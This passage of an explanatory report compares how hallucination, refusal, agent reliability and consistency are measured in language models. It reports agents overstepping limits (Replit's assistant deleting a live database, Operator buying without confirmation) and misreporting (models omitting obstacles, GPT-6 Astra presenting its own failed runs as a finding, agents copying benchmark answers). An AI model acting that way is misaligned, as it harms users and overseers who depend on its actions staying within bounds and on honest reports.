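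Most users would encounter fewer errors than these rates suggest, because the questions are deliberately hard and many chatbots can search the web. But users rarely tell a model that declining to answer is better than being wrong, and it may guess more without that instruction.

### Why other tests give other rates

Published rates for GPT-5 and its close variants range from 1% to 81%:

| Test | What counts as a hallucination | Out of | Rate |
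|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | False claim in a long answer on a well-documented topic | Claims checked | about 1% |
| KGHaluBench, breadth | Answer that does not match the thing asked about | Questions not declined | 8% |
| KGHaluBench, depth | Requested fact that is wrong or missing | Facts requested, where the answer fits the subject | 24% |
| HalluHard, reasoning on, no search | Claim whose citation is wrong or does not support it | Claims checked | 65% |
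| AA-Omniscience, high reasoning | Wrong answer | Answers that are not fully correct | 81% |

Fan and colleagues cite the LongFact figure as a sign that older tests have become too easy. Their benchmark, HalluHard, has 950 opening questions on law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second model asks two follow-up questions in each conversation, and every factual claim needs a citation. The judge finds and reads the cited source, and a claim fails if the source does not exist or does not contain what the tested model attributes to it. For programming questions, the judge instead looks for invented software packages and functions.

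Under this rule a true statement with the wrong citation counts as a hallucination, which helps explain the high rates. A model without web search has to recall the contents of papers and guidelines from memory. Search helped a lot with some tasks and not at all with others:

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | With search | GPT-5.2, reasoning | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
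| Research papers | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

In the questions about research papers, search cut GPT-5.2's rate of faulty references from 28.1% to 6.4%, but the cited sources still didn't support 51.6% of the model's claims. The pharmacologist therefore has to open a cited paper and find the claim, since she would learn little by confirming only that the paper exists.

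Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a model's first answer also reappeared in later answers, so starting a new conversation may be safer than continuing a long one. The judge agreed with human annotators on 88% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim, while the two humans agreed with each other on 92.5%. That level of agreement is reasonable for comparing models that differ by 20 points, but the check covered only about 120 claims, all about research papers.

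Vectara, which sells document search and question-answering software, has run a leaderboard since 2023 that ranks models by how often their summaries contain something the source does not support. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes a newer method that gives a model judge examples of hallucinations labelled by people. Vectara has also replaced its original documents with a larger and harder set. Of the tests here, Vectara's comes closest to the pharmacologist's work, but a summary that leaves out 19 of 20 liver findings would still pass if the remaining one was accurate.

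For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) asked models about things that do not exist, so they needed no answer key. They combined parts of real terms and names into 62,411 invented ones, such as "levamisole dermatitis", and kept only those that appeared nowhere in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Any response other than declining counts as a hallucination. A later web search suggested that 4.6% of the concepts they checked might exist, but removing those did not change the findings.

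The wording of the question mattered a great deal. Gemini 3.6 Flash treated an invented term as real 6% of the time when asked whether it existed, and 42% of the time when asked what it meant. A model is more likely to make something up when the question assumes it exists. "At what dose did the injury occur?" likewise assumes that the paper gives a dose, so the pharmacologist might do better to ask first whether it does. Jung and Gonen did not test questions about papers given to the model, but she could easily try both versions on a few of her papers.

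Choosing a specialist model does not reliably reduce hallucination. MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma, hallucinated on 47% of the questions about invented medical terms, compared with 90% for the general model. BioMistral hallucinated more often than the general Mistral model, at 76% compared with 67%.

Models may also handle invented terms better than obscure real ones. Fan and colleagues found that models usually declined when asked about made-up artworks and papers but guessed about little-known real ones. They suggest that models have seen enough traces of the real items to make a guess worthwhile. Jung and Gonen found that models that declined more on invented concepts also declined more on rare real ones, with a correlation of 0.78. Both findings can hold because the two rates can be correlated without being equal. A model could therefore guess more about a rare disease than a good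 PhantomBench score suggests.

### Declining too often

A model can lower most of these rates just by declining more often. In the "Unknown" task from Bolton and colleagues, "Unknown" was the correct answer to every question, so a program that always printed it would have matched GPT-4's perfect score. A test has to include questions the model should answer, or it will reward refusal.

Jung and Gonen therefore also asked about common real concepts. Most models declined much more often on the invented ones, as they should. But three of the best performers on invented concepts, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, also tended to decline more than other models on real ones, so part of their success came from declining more in general.

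In *KGHaluBench*, Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured refusals on real subjects. They picked people, places, businesses and works at random from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and asked models for a short overview of each that included three particular facts. For the actor Robin Williams, these were his occupation, place of birth and children. Models earned a point for each correct fact and one point for declining.

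| Model | Declined | Weighted accuracy | Breadth hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 10% | 66% | 8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 50% | 50% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.4% | 48% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49% | 46% | 13% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 56% | 29% | 50% |

GPT-5-mini and GPT-4.1-mini appear about equally accurate, but GPT-5-mini received one point out of three for each question it declined, which added about 17 percentage points to its score before an adjustment for difficulty. It gave users clearly fewer correct facts than GPT-4.1-mini, though far fewer of its answers failed to match the subject. GPT-oss-20B declined more than half the questions, and half of the answers it gave still failed to match the subject, so frequent refusals do not show that the remaining answers are dependable. GPT-5 declined far less often than GPT-5-mini and had about the same breadth rate, which suggests that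 greater knowledge is a better way to avoid errors than frequent refusals.

Models sometimes invent things even when they decline to answer. Jung and Gonen read 64 responses that their judge had counted as declining and found false or invented information in 17% of them. When asked about a made-up "Delta Air train crash", Qwen 3 8B replied that no such event seemed to be documented, then invented a 2017 incident in which a train derailment delayed a Delta plane.

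A refusal helps the user mainly because it is visible. Suppose the pharmacologist wants the dose from each of her 100 papers. A cautious model gives 60 doses, 3 of them wrong, and declines 40 times. A bolder one gives 95, 15 of them wrong, and declines 5 times. The bolder model supplies 23 more correct doses, but its errors look exactly like its correct answers, so she would have to check all 95 to find them. If she can accept errors in 5% of the doses a model gives her, she can use the cautious model's 60 unchecked and look up the other 40 herself. The bolder model saves her more work only if she can accept errors in about 16%.

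Some of those 40 papers may state the dose clearly, in which case the refusal is a failure of document recall. She at least knows which papers to open, which she wouldn't if a summary had left out findings. Robertson and colleagues suggest that a model that declines should also tell users how to find reliable information themselves. Here, the model could name the table in each paper where the dose should appear, so that she could check 40 pages instead of reading 40 papers.

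## Repeatability and confidence in agents

So far the pharmacologist's model has only written text, which she could read before using. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a search engine, a spreadsheet or an email account, to carry out a task in many steps. She might ask one to find new trials of her drug, add their results to her table, and email the researchers whose papers omit the dose. If it misreads the papers, it may overwrite correct entries or ask 40 researchers for doses they have already published, all before she has checked its work.

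Small error rates also add up over many steps. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will finish a 20-step task without a mistake only 82% of the time.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects failures of deployed products. Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that used websites on a person's behalf, made a purchase without asking the user to confirm it. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline refused to pay, and a tribunal in British Columbia held it responsible for what the chatbot had said.

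The pharmacologist can't foresee such events from an average success rate. She also needs to know whether the agent would get the same result if she ran it again, whether it can handle a database outage, whether it flags work that is probably wrong, and how much damage it does when it fails.

### Four dimensions from safety engineering

Engineers in other fields have asked these questions for decades. Aviation standards require flight-critical software to behave the same way every time, and manufacturers test sensors under extreme temperatures and vibration. Nuclear analysts model thousands of possible failures and estimate the probability of each. Aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Rabanser and colleagues derive four dimensions of reliability from such practices: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They use "safety"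 to mean only that an agent does limited damage when it fails at a legitimate task, which excludes deliberate attacks.

Engineers usually define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues do not calculate this probability for agents, because nobody has listed the demands an agent will meet or settled what counts as a failure. An agent might issue the right refund but skip the identity check, and there is no agreed rule for whether it has failed. The researchers instead offer twelve measures, each scored from 0 to 1, with higher scores better. The last column gives the range of scores across 15 agents on Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, where the researchers publish their results.

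| Dimension | Measure | What a high score means | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Repeated runs all succeed or all fail | 0.55–0.87 |
| | Choice of actions | Repeated runs use the same mix of actions | 0.77–0.90 |
| | Order of actions | Repeated runs follow the same sequence | 0.58–0.78 |
| | Resources | Cost, time and number of calls vary little | 0.68–0.81 |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy holds up when tools fail | 0.81–1.00 |
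| | Environment | Accuracy holds up when data formats change | 0.82–1.00 |
| | Prompts | Accuracy holds up under reworded instructions | 0.76–0.96 |
| Predictability | Calibration | Stated confidence matches the success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
| | Discrimination | Successes get higher confidence than failures | 0.54–0.75 |
| | Brier score | Confidence is close to the result on each task | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | Compliance | Few tasks involve a broken rule | 0.67–0.99 |
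| | Harm | Violations are mild when they occur | 0.39–0.88 |

The overall score averages consistency, robustness and the Brier score. It excludes safety because an average can hide a rare disaster. An agent that breaks a rule in 6% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.5, still has a safety score of 0.97 (1 − 0.06 × 0.5).

### How the researchers tested agents

The 15 models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and were released between March 2024 and May 2026. They were tested on two benchmarks, GAIA and tau-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files and calculating, and people typically get more than 90% of them right. In tau-bench, the agent acts as an airline's customer-service representative, talking to a simulated customer and changing bookings in a database. It succeeds only if the final database matches the correct one.

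Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in 24 of tau-bench's 50 airline tasks, so the study used only the other 26. The faulty tasks had distorted calibration as well as accuracy, because an agent that solved a task and reported high confidence looked overconfident when it was marked wrong. Calibration improved clearly after these tasks were removed.

Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers turned off random sampling where they could, so the remaining variation should come from causes such as tiny rounding differences on busy servers. Reasoning models do not offer this setting, so they ran with their defaults. They may look less consistent than the older models partly because their sampling was still on, which could hide some of the progress over time.

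To test robustness, GPT-4o rewrote each instruction five times in the style of a hurried user, with abbreviations and typing errors. Other tests made tools fail, renamed data fields or changed date formats. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o then checked the records for broken rules.

### Two agents that succeed 80% of the time

Suppose one agent always solves the same eight of ten tasks and always fails the other two. A second agent has an 80% chance of solving each task. Both are 80% accurate, but only the second might give different refunds to two customers who make the same request.

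Rabanser and colleagues measure the difference with outcome consistency. If p is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a task, then:

Outcome consistency = the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks

A task that always succeeds (p = 1) or always fails (p = 0) scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. The agent with fixed results therefore averages 1, while the variable agent scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² on every task and averages 0.36.

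| | Fixed results | 80% chance on every task |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Tasks solved at least once in five runs | 80% | more than 99.9% |
| Tasks solved in all five runs | 80% | 33% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |

The fixed agent is easier to manage, because the airline can find the two kinds of request the agent gets wrong and send those to staff. But the variable agent is better if the user can easily recognise a success and a failed attempt does no harm. A programmer whose tests show whether the code works can rerun the agent until they pass, but the airline cannot just try again after the agent has refunded the wrong amount.

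Under this formula, an agent that fails consistently scores as high as one that succeeds consistently. The least accurate agent on the tracker succeeds 16.7% of the time but has the fifth-highest outcome consistency, 0.80. A consistency score is therefore hard to interpret without the agent's accuracy.

Testing an agent only five times also tends to make it look more consistent than it is. The variable agent will sometimes succeed five times in a row by luck, and that task then scores 1. On average it would score about 0.49 in a five-run test, and an agent that succeeded at random half the time would score 0.20 instead of the 0 it would score over many runs. Princeton University says the score should describe the runs that took place, not estimate a longer series, which is reasonable as long as readers do not treat the score as a forecast.

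The first version of the study used a faulty formula that gave zero to every task whose five runs did not all agree. *New Paper*, a summary of that version by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, reported outcome consistency between 30% and 75%. Because of the error, these figures are the share of tasks on which all five runs had the same result. That share is easier to understand than the corrected score, but the two are not directly comparable.

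The corrected scores give a rough estimate of the share of tasks with mixed results. With five runs, a task scores 0.36 if one run differs from the other four and 0.04 if the runs split three to two. The highest score on the tracker, 0.87, therefore corresponds to mixed results on 14% to 20% of tasks, and the lowest, 0.55, to mixed results on 47% to 70%.

### Confidence that helps and confidence that does not

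Suppose three agents each attempt the same ten tasks and get the same eight right. Agent A reports 80% confidence on every task. Agent B reports 95% on the eight successes and 30% on the two failures. Agent C reports 60% on the successes and 50% on the failures.

Calibration measures how closely an agent's confidence matches its success rate. The tester groups tasks with similar confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group, averages the gaps weighted by group size, and subtracts the result from 1. Agent A has one group, with 80% confidence and 80% success, so its calibration score is a perfect 1.

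Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half. It is 1 when every success has higher confidence than every failure, and 0.5 when confidence is no better than a coin toss at telling them apart. Agent A's confidence figures are all the same, so its discrimination is 0.5.

The Brier score looks at each task separately. It squares the gap between the confidence and the result, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0, and subtracts the average from 1. For Agent A:

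1 − (8 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8²) / 10 = 0.84

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence on successes | 80% | 95% | 60% |
| Confidence on failures | 80% | 30% | 50% |
| Calibration | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| Discrimination | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Brier score | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.82 |

If the tasks were ten papers, the pharmacologist could use Agent A's confidence to estimate that two contained errors, but not to identify which two, so she would have to check all ten. She could use Agent B's confidence to find the two bad papers, although Agent B is less well calibrated. Agent C's confidence would also help once she noticed that its failures come at the lower end of its confidence range. Yet Agent A ranks above Agent C on the Brier score. Since the overall reliability score uses only the Brier score from this dimension, it can favour an agent whose confidence is useless for deciding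 what to check.

The study collected confidence estimates after the agent had finished. The pharmacologist can still correct her table at that point, but the airline's agent has already issued the refund. To prevent the damage, a warning would have to come before the last irreversible step, and the study did not test warnings that early.

Rabanser and colleagues chose this kind of self-rating because ordinary customers can use it. Other methods require either access to the model's internal probabilities, which companies generally do not expose, or a second model to review the work.

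### What the agents scored

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that 24 months of rising accuracy brought only small improvements in reliability. The gains were moderate on tau-bench and barely visible on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors, according to Princeton University. One possible reason is that tau-bench limits the agent to a short list of actions, while GAIA lets it browse the open web.

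Consistency remained low, and agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again. They chose similar actions each time but varied the order, which makes their work harder to audit. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. The researchers suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a problem and so vary more between runs. The pattern may also arise partly because weaker models fail the same tasks every time. Some models became more consistent on GAIA's hardest questions because they failed the same ones every time.

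Cost varied too, especially on GAIA, and became less predictable as questions got harder. Gemini and Claude models took many more actions on difficult tasks. Someone paying per action could not budget from one trial run.

Calibration improved noticeably in newer models, but some of that improvement could come from higher accuracy alone. If an agent always reports 90% confidence and its success rate rises from 50% to 80%, its calibration score rises from 0.60 to 0.90, even though it is no better at predicting which tasks it will fail. The tracker's most accurate agent, with an 80% success rate, scores 0.80 for calibration, 0.81 for the Brier score and 0.54 for discrimination. These are close to the 0.80, 0.80 and 0.50 that an agent with the same success rate would score if it claimed complete certainty on every task.

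Discrimination improved on tau-bench, though from a very low level, and stagnated or got worse on GAIA. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 could raise their accuracy on tau-bench by dropping the tasks they were least confident about, and their gains were modest. The tracker's top-ranked agent does better, with a discrimination of 0.75 and a calibration of 0.93, but it is five percentage points less accurate than the most accurate agent.

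Most agents lost little accuracy when tools failed, but this result is weaker than it looks because the simulated faults were mild. The test software interfered with 20% of tool calls, but in the published pseudocode it retried each one up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. A fault reached the agent only if all three retries failed, which would happen in about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). The researchers also say that their changes to data formats cover only some of what happens in practice.

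Rewording the instructions lowered accuracy more than technical faults did, particularly on GAIA, where a slightly different reading can lead an agent to run a different search. The size of this effect is uncertain for two reasons. The score divides average accuracy after rewording by average accuracy before, so it misses changes that cancel out, as in the paraphrase tests on single questions. Also, the only filter on GPT-4o's rewordings removed very short ones, so a rewording could make a task easier or harder. In a published example, the original asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, while one rewording asks directly about Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify the city.

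Newer models broke fewer rules. On tau-bench the rules covered unauthorised changes, identity checks, correct payments and customers who press for exceptions. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. Severe violations were rare, but the scoring understates severity. GPT-4o, which judged the violations, was instructed to rate a leak of personal data as high severity, worth 6 to 8 points out of 10, while the harm measure counts everything up to 8 points as medium or low. Even so, ten of the 15 agents have a harm score of 0.50 or below, so their average violation was of at least medium severity. GPT-4o could also have misjudged some cases, and the researchers leave checking its verdicts against people's to future work.

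### How far the results carry

The two benchmarks cover only a small part of what people use agents for. Tau-bench has 26 tasks, so outcome consistency falls by almost 0.04 if a single task goes from the same result in all five runs to a three-to-two split. The researchers used only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, for each benchmark, and another could give different results. Developers have released stronger models since May 2026, so these scores should not be used to judge today's best agents.

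The team had already found problems with the scaffold while preparing the final version. Agents on GAIA could open a file containing the right answers, or look them up on websites that host copies of the benchmark. An agent that copies answers can look both accurate and consistent. The scaffold also lacked a component for reading spreadsheets, so agents failed every task that included one. Princeton University has fixed these faults, but they show how easily the software around an agent can distort measurements of the agent itself.

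Turning off random sampling may have made the agents look more consistent than they are in use, where people may leave it on because it helps with some tasks. Rabanser and colleagues argue that their measures would have exposed the faults behind the Replit, Operator and similar incidents before release, but they did not test those products. A test can show that an agent wrongly deletes databases only if someone thinks to include a database that the agent must not delete.

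### Is this just capability under another name?

As long as agents make mistakes, two with the same accuracy can differ as much as the two in the 80% example. An agent that never failed would be perfectly consistent, and perfectly calibrated if it always reported full confidence, so critics could say that developers need only make agents more capable. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect agents but reply that current ones are far from perfect, and that researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve.

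The published scores support the critics more than this reply suggests. Across the 15 agents on the tracker, accuracy and overall reliability correlate at about 0.92. Accuracy also sets a minimum for outcome consistency. An agent that succeeds on 80% of runs must have a true consistency of at least 0.36, and the minimum rises to 0.81 at 95% success and 0.96 at 99%. The measures are therefore less independent of accuracy than the researchers intended.

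How far reliability lags behind accuracy also depends on how one measures progress. Accuracy rises from 16.7% for the lowest-ranked agent to 74.6% for the highest, while reliability rises only from 0.69 to 0.87. But reliability has less room to rise, because even a very weak agent scores 0.69. As a share of the distance from the lowest-ranked agent's score to a perfect score, the gain is 70% for accuracy and 58% for reliability. It is only 36% for consistency alone, so the claim of a lag is strongest there.

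Separate measurement is still useful. The most accurate agent ties for the lowest discrimination with one that succeeds only 28% of the time, which nobody could have predicted from accuracy. *New Paper* also reports that the measures were chosen before the experiments were run, which reduces the risk that they were picked to fit the conclusion.

They also estimate that, for agents that act alone where a lot is at stake, the question would stop mattering once accuracy reached between 99.9% and 99.999%. An airline with 10,000 requests a day would make 100 errors a day at 99% accuracy and ten at 99.9%. They note that a straight line through their results would reach full reliability in about three years, but they expect each tenfold cut in failures to be as hard as the one before, and two years of results cannot show which is right.

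### When variation is welcome

A second objection is that people do not always want consistency. As with reworded questions, variation can be welcome in creative work, and an agent that always follows the same steps may get stuck where a more flexible one would find another way. Rabanser and colleagues agree and advise users to leave out or give less weight to the measures that do not suit their purpose.

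The objection applies mostly to the steps the agent takes and much less to the result. The pharmacologist may not care which database the agent searches first, as long as it finds the same trials and enters the same doses. She would care about the steps if a journal asked her to document the search so that others could repeat it. A company that must explain its decisions to a regulator would care about them too.

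### Chatbots asked the same questions every day

Five runs of a test show little about how a model will behave over several weeks, because the company may update the model and the web pages it searches may change. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact has started to measure this with chatbots. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, its staff asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks. They tested five models, according to Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds*.

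In Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, fact checkers marked repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. Some questions were simple and factual, and others concerned contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The five criteria were factual accuracy, transparency about sources and uncertainty, up-to-date information, consistency, and civic responsibility, which includes balance on democratic questions. The benchmark defines consistency as giving materially the same answer over time and when people ask in different ways. This definition combines repetition and rewording, although a model can handle one well and the other badly.

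Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central false claim behind the more sensitive questions. Full Fact found clear inconsistencies in only a few cases, including one where a model stopped giving a coherent answer. More often, chatbots presented old information as current, or gave a rule for one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere.

A chatbot that gives the English rule every day to somebody in Scotland is consistent but wrong every time. An answer should also change on the day the government changes a policy. Testers therefore need a correct answer for each date to tell a good change from a bad one. Full Fact's staff wrote such reference answers, and the amount of work this takes helps explain why the first report covers only 22 questions.

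An earlier trial shows how answers change when new information appears. From February 2026, Full Fact asked Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models about false claims just before it published an article debunking them, and again afterwards. In the first five months it recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after. In five of the six, a chatbot repeated an old error. In the sixth, Grok withdrew a false quotation it had attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, and then claimed that Mamdani was not the mayor.

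These counts are not error rates, because they do not include the number of questions asked. They also do not prove that the articles caused the corrections, since an answer might have changed by chance or after an update. The evidence that an article caused a correction is stronger where the chatbot cited it, as Grok and one Gemini model did when they corrected their answers about a fake picture of Earth from the Artemis II mission. Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro still called the picture real.

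OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had used the interface for software developers, which differs from the products most people use. Google also said that the Gemini models were out of date and that its website consistently debunked the same claims in a retest. The objection about the interface is fair and limits what the trial shows about ordinary users' experience. The retest is weaker evidence, because Google ran it after Full Fact had contacted it, when there were already articles online for Gemini to find.

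The pharmacologist can run a small version of the daily test herself. She could pick ten papers whose results she has already checked and give them to her agent every Monday with the same instructions. If an answer flips back and forth, chance is the likely cause, and she should run important papers more than once. If several answers change in the same week and stay changed, the company has probably updated the model, and she should repeat her checks before adding more to the table.

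## From separate test results to a decision to rely

Suppose the pharmacologist has a score for each property she cares about. Her model usually keeps its answer when she rewords a question, finds most of the relevant passages, rarely invents a dose, and produces much the same table every Monday. She still has to decide whether to use the table in her review, and how much of it to check first. No single score is enough to decide this, because each measures only one kind of failure, on questions other than her own.

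### Whether good scores carry over

Models that score well on one measure tend to score well on others. In the Princeton agent tests, for example, the more accurate agents were mostly the more reliable ones, even though reliability lagged behind accuracy. But such correlations come from comparing weak models with strong ones. Someone choosing among the leading models is comparing scores within a much narrower range, where the ranking changes from task to task.

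The research organisation Epoch AI merges many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks the index down by subject. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall, but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, had a similar profile on GDPx, a set of 206 tasks in 11 fields from chip design to law. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks it first overall but calls it bad at software engineering. A programmer who chose the model with the best overall result could have picked the wrong one both times.

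### Errors on easy questions

With people, success on hard problems is good evidence of success on easy ones. An accountant who can value a pension fund can be trusted to add up a column of figures. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested whether the same holds for several families of language models. Questions that people found easy were generally easier for the models too. But at every level of difficulty, even the lowest, the models made mistakes that people did not reliably spot.

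They also found that early models often avoided answering a question, while larger and more heavily trained ones tended to give a plausible wrong answer instead. Answers became more stable when questions were reworded, though some instability remained at every level of difficulty.

The word "unreliable" needs some care, because the newer models also got more questions right. A model that stops avoiding questions can give both more right answers and more wrong ones, like the bolder of the two models that extracted doses. Andreas Kaltenbrunner, who reviewed the work for Science Media Centre Spain, said one of its main findings was that plausible errors had replaced avoidance.

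Wout Schellaert, one of the researchers, argued in the AlphaGalileo press release *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable* that supervision by users is not the solution, because people rely on models too much and cannot recognise wrong results at different levels of difficulty. That would be a serious problem for the pharmacologist, whose whole plan depends on checking. Checking may still be useful, though, because how many errors it catches depends on the task, and comparing a dose with a named table is much easier than judging an unsupported answer.

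The study is out of date as a description of current models. Zhou and colleagues added notes showing similar faults in o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other models of late 2024, but these were anecdotal examples without error rates. Some models, such as Gemini 4 Carbon, have since begun avoiding questions again, although Claude Fable 5.1 combined higher accuracy with a high hallucination rate. After using Claude Fable 5.2, Mollick (2026) wrote in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that its unevenness is "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". This is the judgement of one experienced user with early access, and confirming it would require repeating the 2024 comparison on current models.

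Faulty answer keys, like those in the first version of AA-LCR, make such a comparison difficult. If 3% of the keys are wrong, a model that fails on 1% of the questions with correct keys scores about 96%. A tester may then blame all of the model's errors on faulty keys and declare the benchmark solved.

In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) revised examples from 15 popular benchmarks to remove wrong labels and ambiguous questions, and called the results "platinum" benchmarks. Some model failures disappeared after these revisions, but the leading models of the time still failed on simple tasks, including elementary school maths word problems. Many of the remaining failures followed previously unidentified patterns.

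A failure that recurs on one kind of input matters more to some users than its average rate suggests. If a model misreads one layout of dose table, its failure rate on a benchmark may be only 0.5%, while a pharmacologist whose papers all come from a journal with that layout will find errors almost everywhere. Developers have replaced the models that Vendrow and colleagues tested, so those models' scores no longer apply, but accurate answer keys matter even more now that real errors are rarer.

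### Better on one test, worse on another

A new model can improve on one test and get worse on another. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI says that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. Mowshowitz's (2026) commentary on the models' safety documentation, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that they scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests.

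An unreported obstacle is harmful because it makes other errors harder to find. Suppose the pharmacologist's agent cannot open six of her 100 papers. If it reports this, she can read the six herself. But if it enters "no liver injury" for them without telling her, she has six unsupported answers and no reason to check them.

Fewer errors can therefore leave a user worse off. In an invented example, an old agent makes a mistake on 4% of tasks and its reports let the user catch 80% of these, so mistakes get through on 0.8% of tasks. A new agent makes mistakes on only 3%, but its less candid reports let the user catch just half, so 1.5% get through. OpenAI's results do not show whether GPT-6.2 Astra leaves users better or worse off in this way, and a buyer who saw only the result on improper actions would not know to ask about it.

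Early users of GPT-6.2 also had problems that its benchmark scores had not led them to expect. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that testers encountered unproductive loops, tasks that ended too early and confusing replies. OpenAI believes that some of them missed last-minute improvements to the models. If so, they tested a slightly different version from the one customers received, which is a reason to record the exact version with any result. But *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes feedback that was still mostly negative more than a week after the launch. Users complained that Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what they want. This feedback does not come from a random sample, but it concerns a skill that a benchmark with precise instructions hardly tests.

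### A trial on real work

Epoch AI has tried to directly measure the gap between benchmarks and work by giving models tasks that its own staff do. Hong (November 2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard Epoch sets for an employee, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its Capabilities Index.

The October round tested six models on 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Graders compared each piece of work with a rubric listing what they would expect from a human colleague. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the rubric items on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, explain that this is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised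 every submission if a person had made it.

The models may also have met mostly the easier rubric items, so 65% doesn't mean that they had done 65% of the job. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about those models' abilities. The experiment may have satisfied many items on a rubric, but anyone who acted on that finding would have been misled. In another case, Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a simple one. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that required judgement.

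The trial's eleven tasks all came from one research organisation, so they are weak evidence about hospitals or law firms. Hong and colleagues also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, so the selection partly favoured tasks that models had not yet mastered. "None met the standard" is accurate for those tasks but understates how much of Epoch's work a model can do.

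The gap between benchmark scores and finished work exists partly because small failure rates add up across the items on a rubric, as they do across an agent's steps.

### Passing three tests at once

The pharmacologist faces the same arithmetic. She needs an answer that stays the same under rewording, includes everything relevant and contains nothing invented. Suppose her model meets each criterion on 90 of 100 questions. How many answers meet all three depends on where the failures fall:

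| Where the failures fall | Questions with a failure | Questions that pass all three |
|---|---|---|
| The same ten questions fail every criterion | 10 | 90 |
| Failures are independent | 27.1 on average | 72.9 on average |
| Ten different questions fail each criterion | 30 | 70 |

The middle row is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. The other two rows are the limits. In general, the joint pass rate can be no higher than the lowest separate rate and no lower than 100% minus the sum of the separate failure rates, or zero if that sum exceeds 100%. With five criteria at 90%, the range widens to between 50% and 90%.

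Independence is only a convenient assumption. If some papers are badly scanned, a model may fail all three criteria on those papers, which raises the joint rate towards 90%. The joint rate falls if avoiding one kind of failure makes another more likely. For example, a model that writes long answers to avoid omissions has more chances to invent something, so different answers fail for different reasons.

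This rule can also show when figures do not count the same thing. In Wisedocs' August test on medical records, Claude Opus 5 scored 86.1% for completeness and 88.6% for accuracy. If both figures had counted the same answers in the same way, at least 74.7% of answers would have been both complete and accurate. Only 59.4% passed overall, so the overall score must have used a further requirement or a different way of combining the judges' votes.

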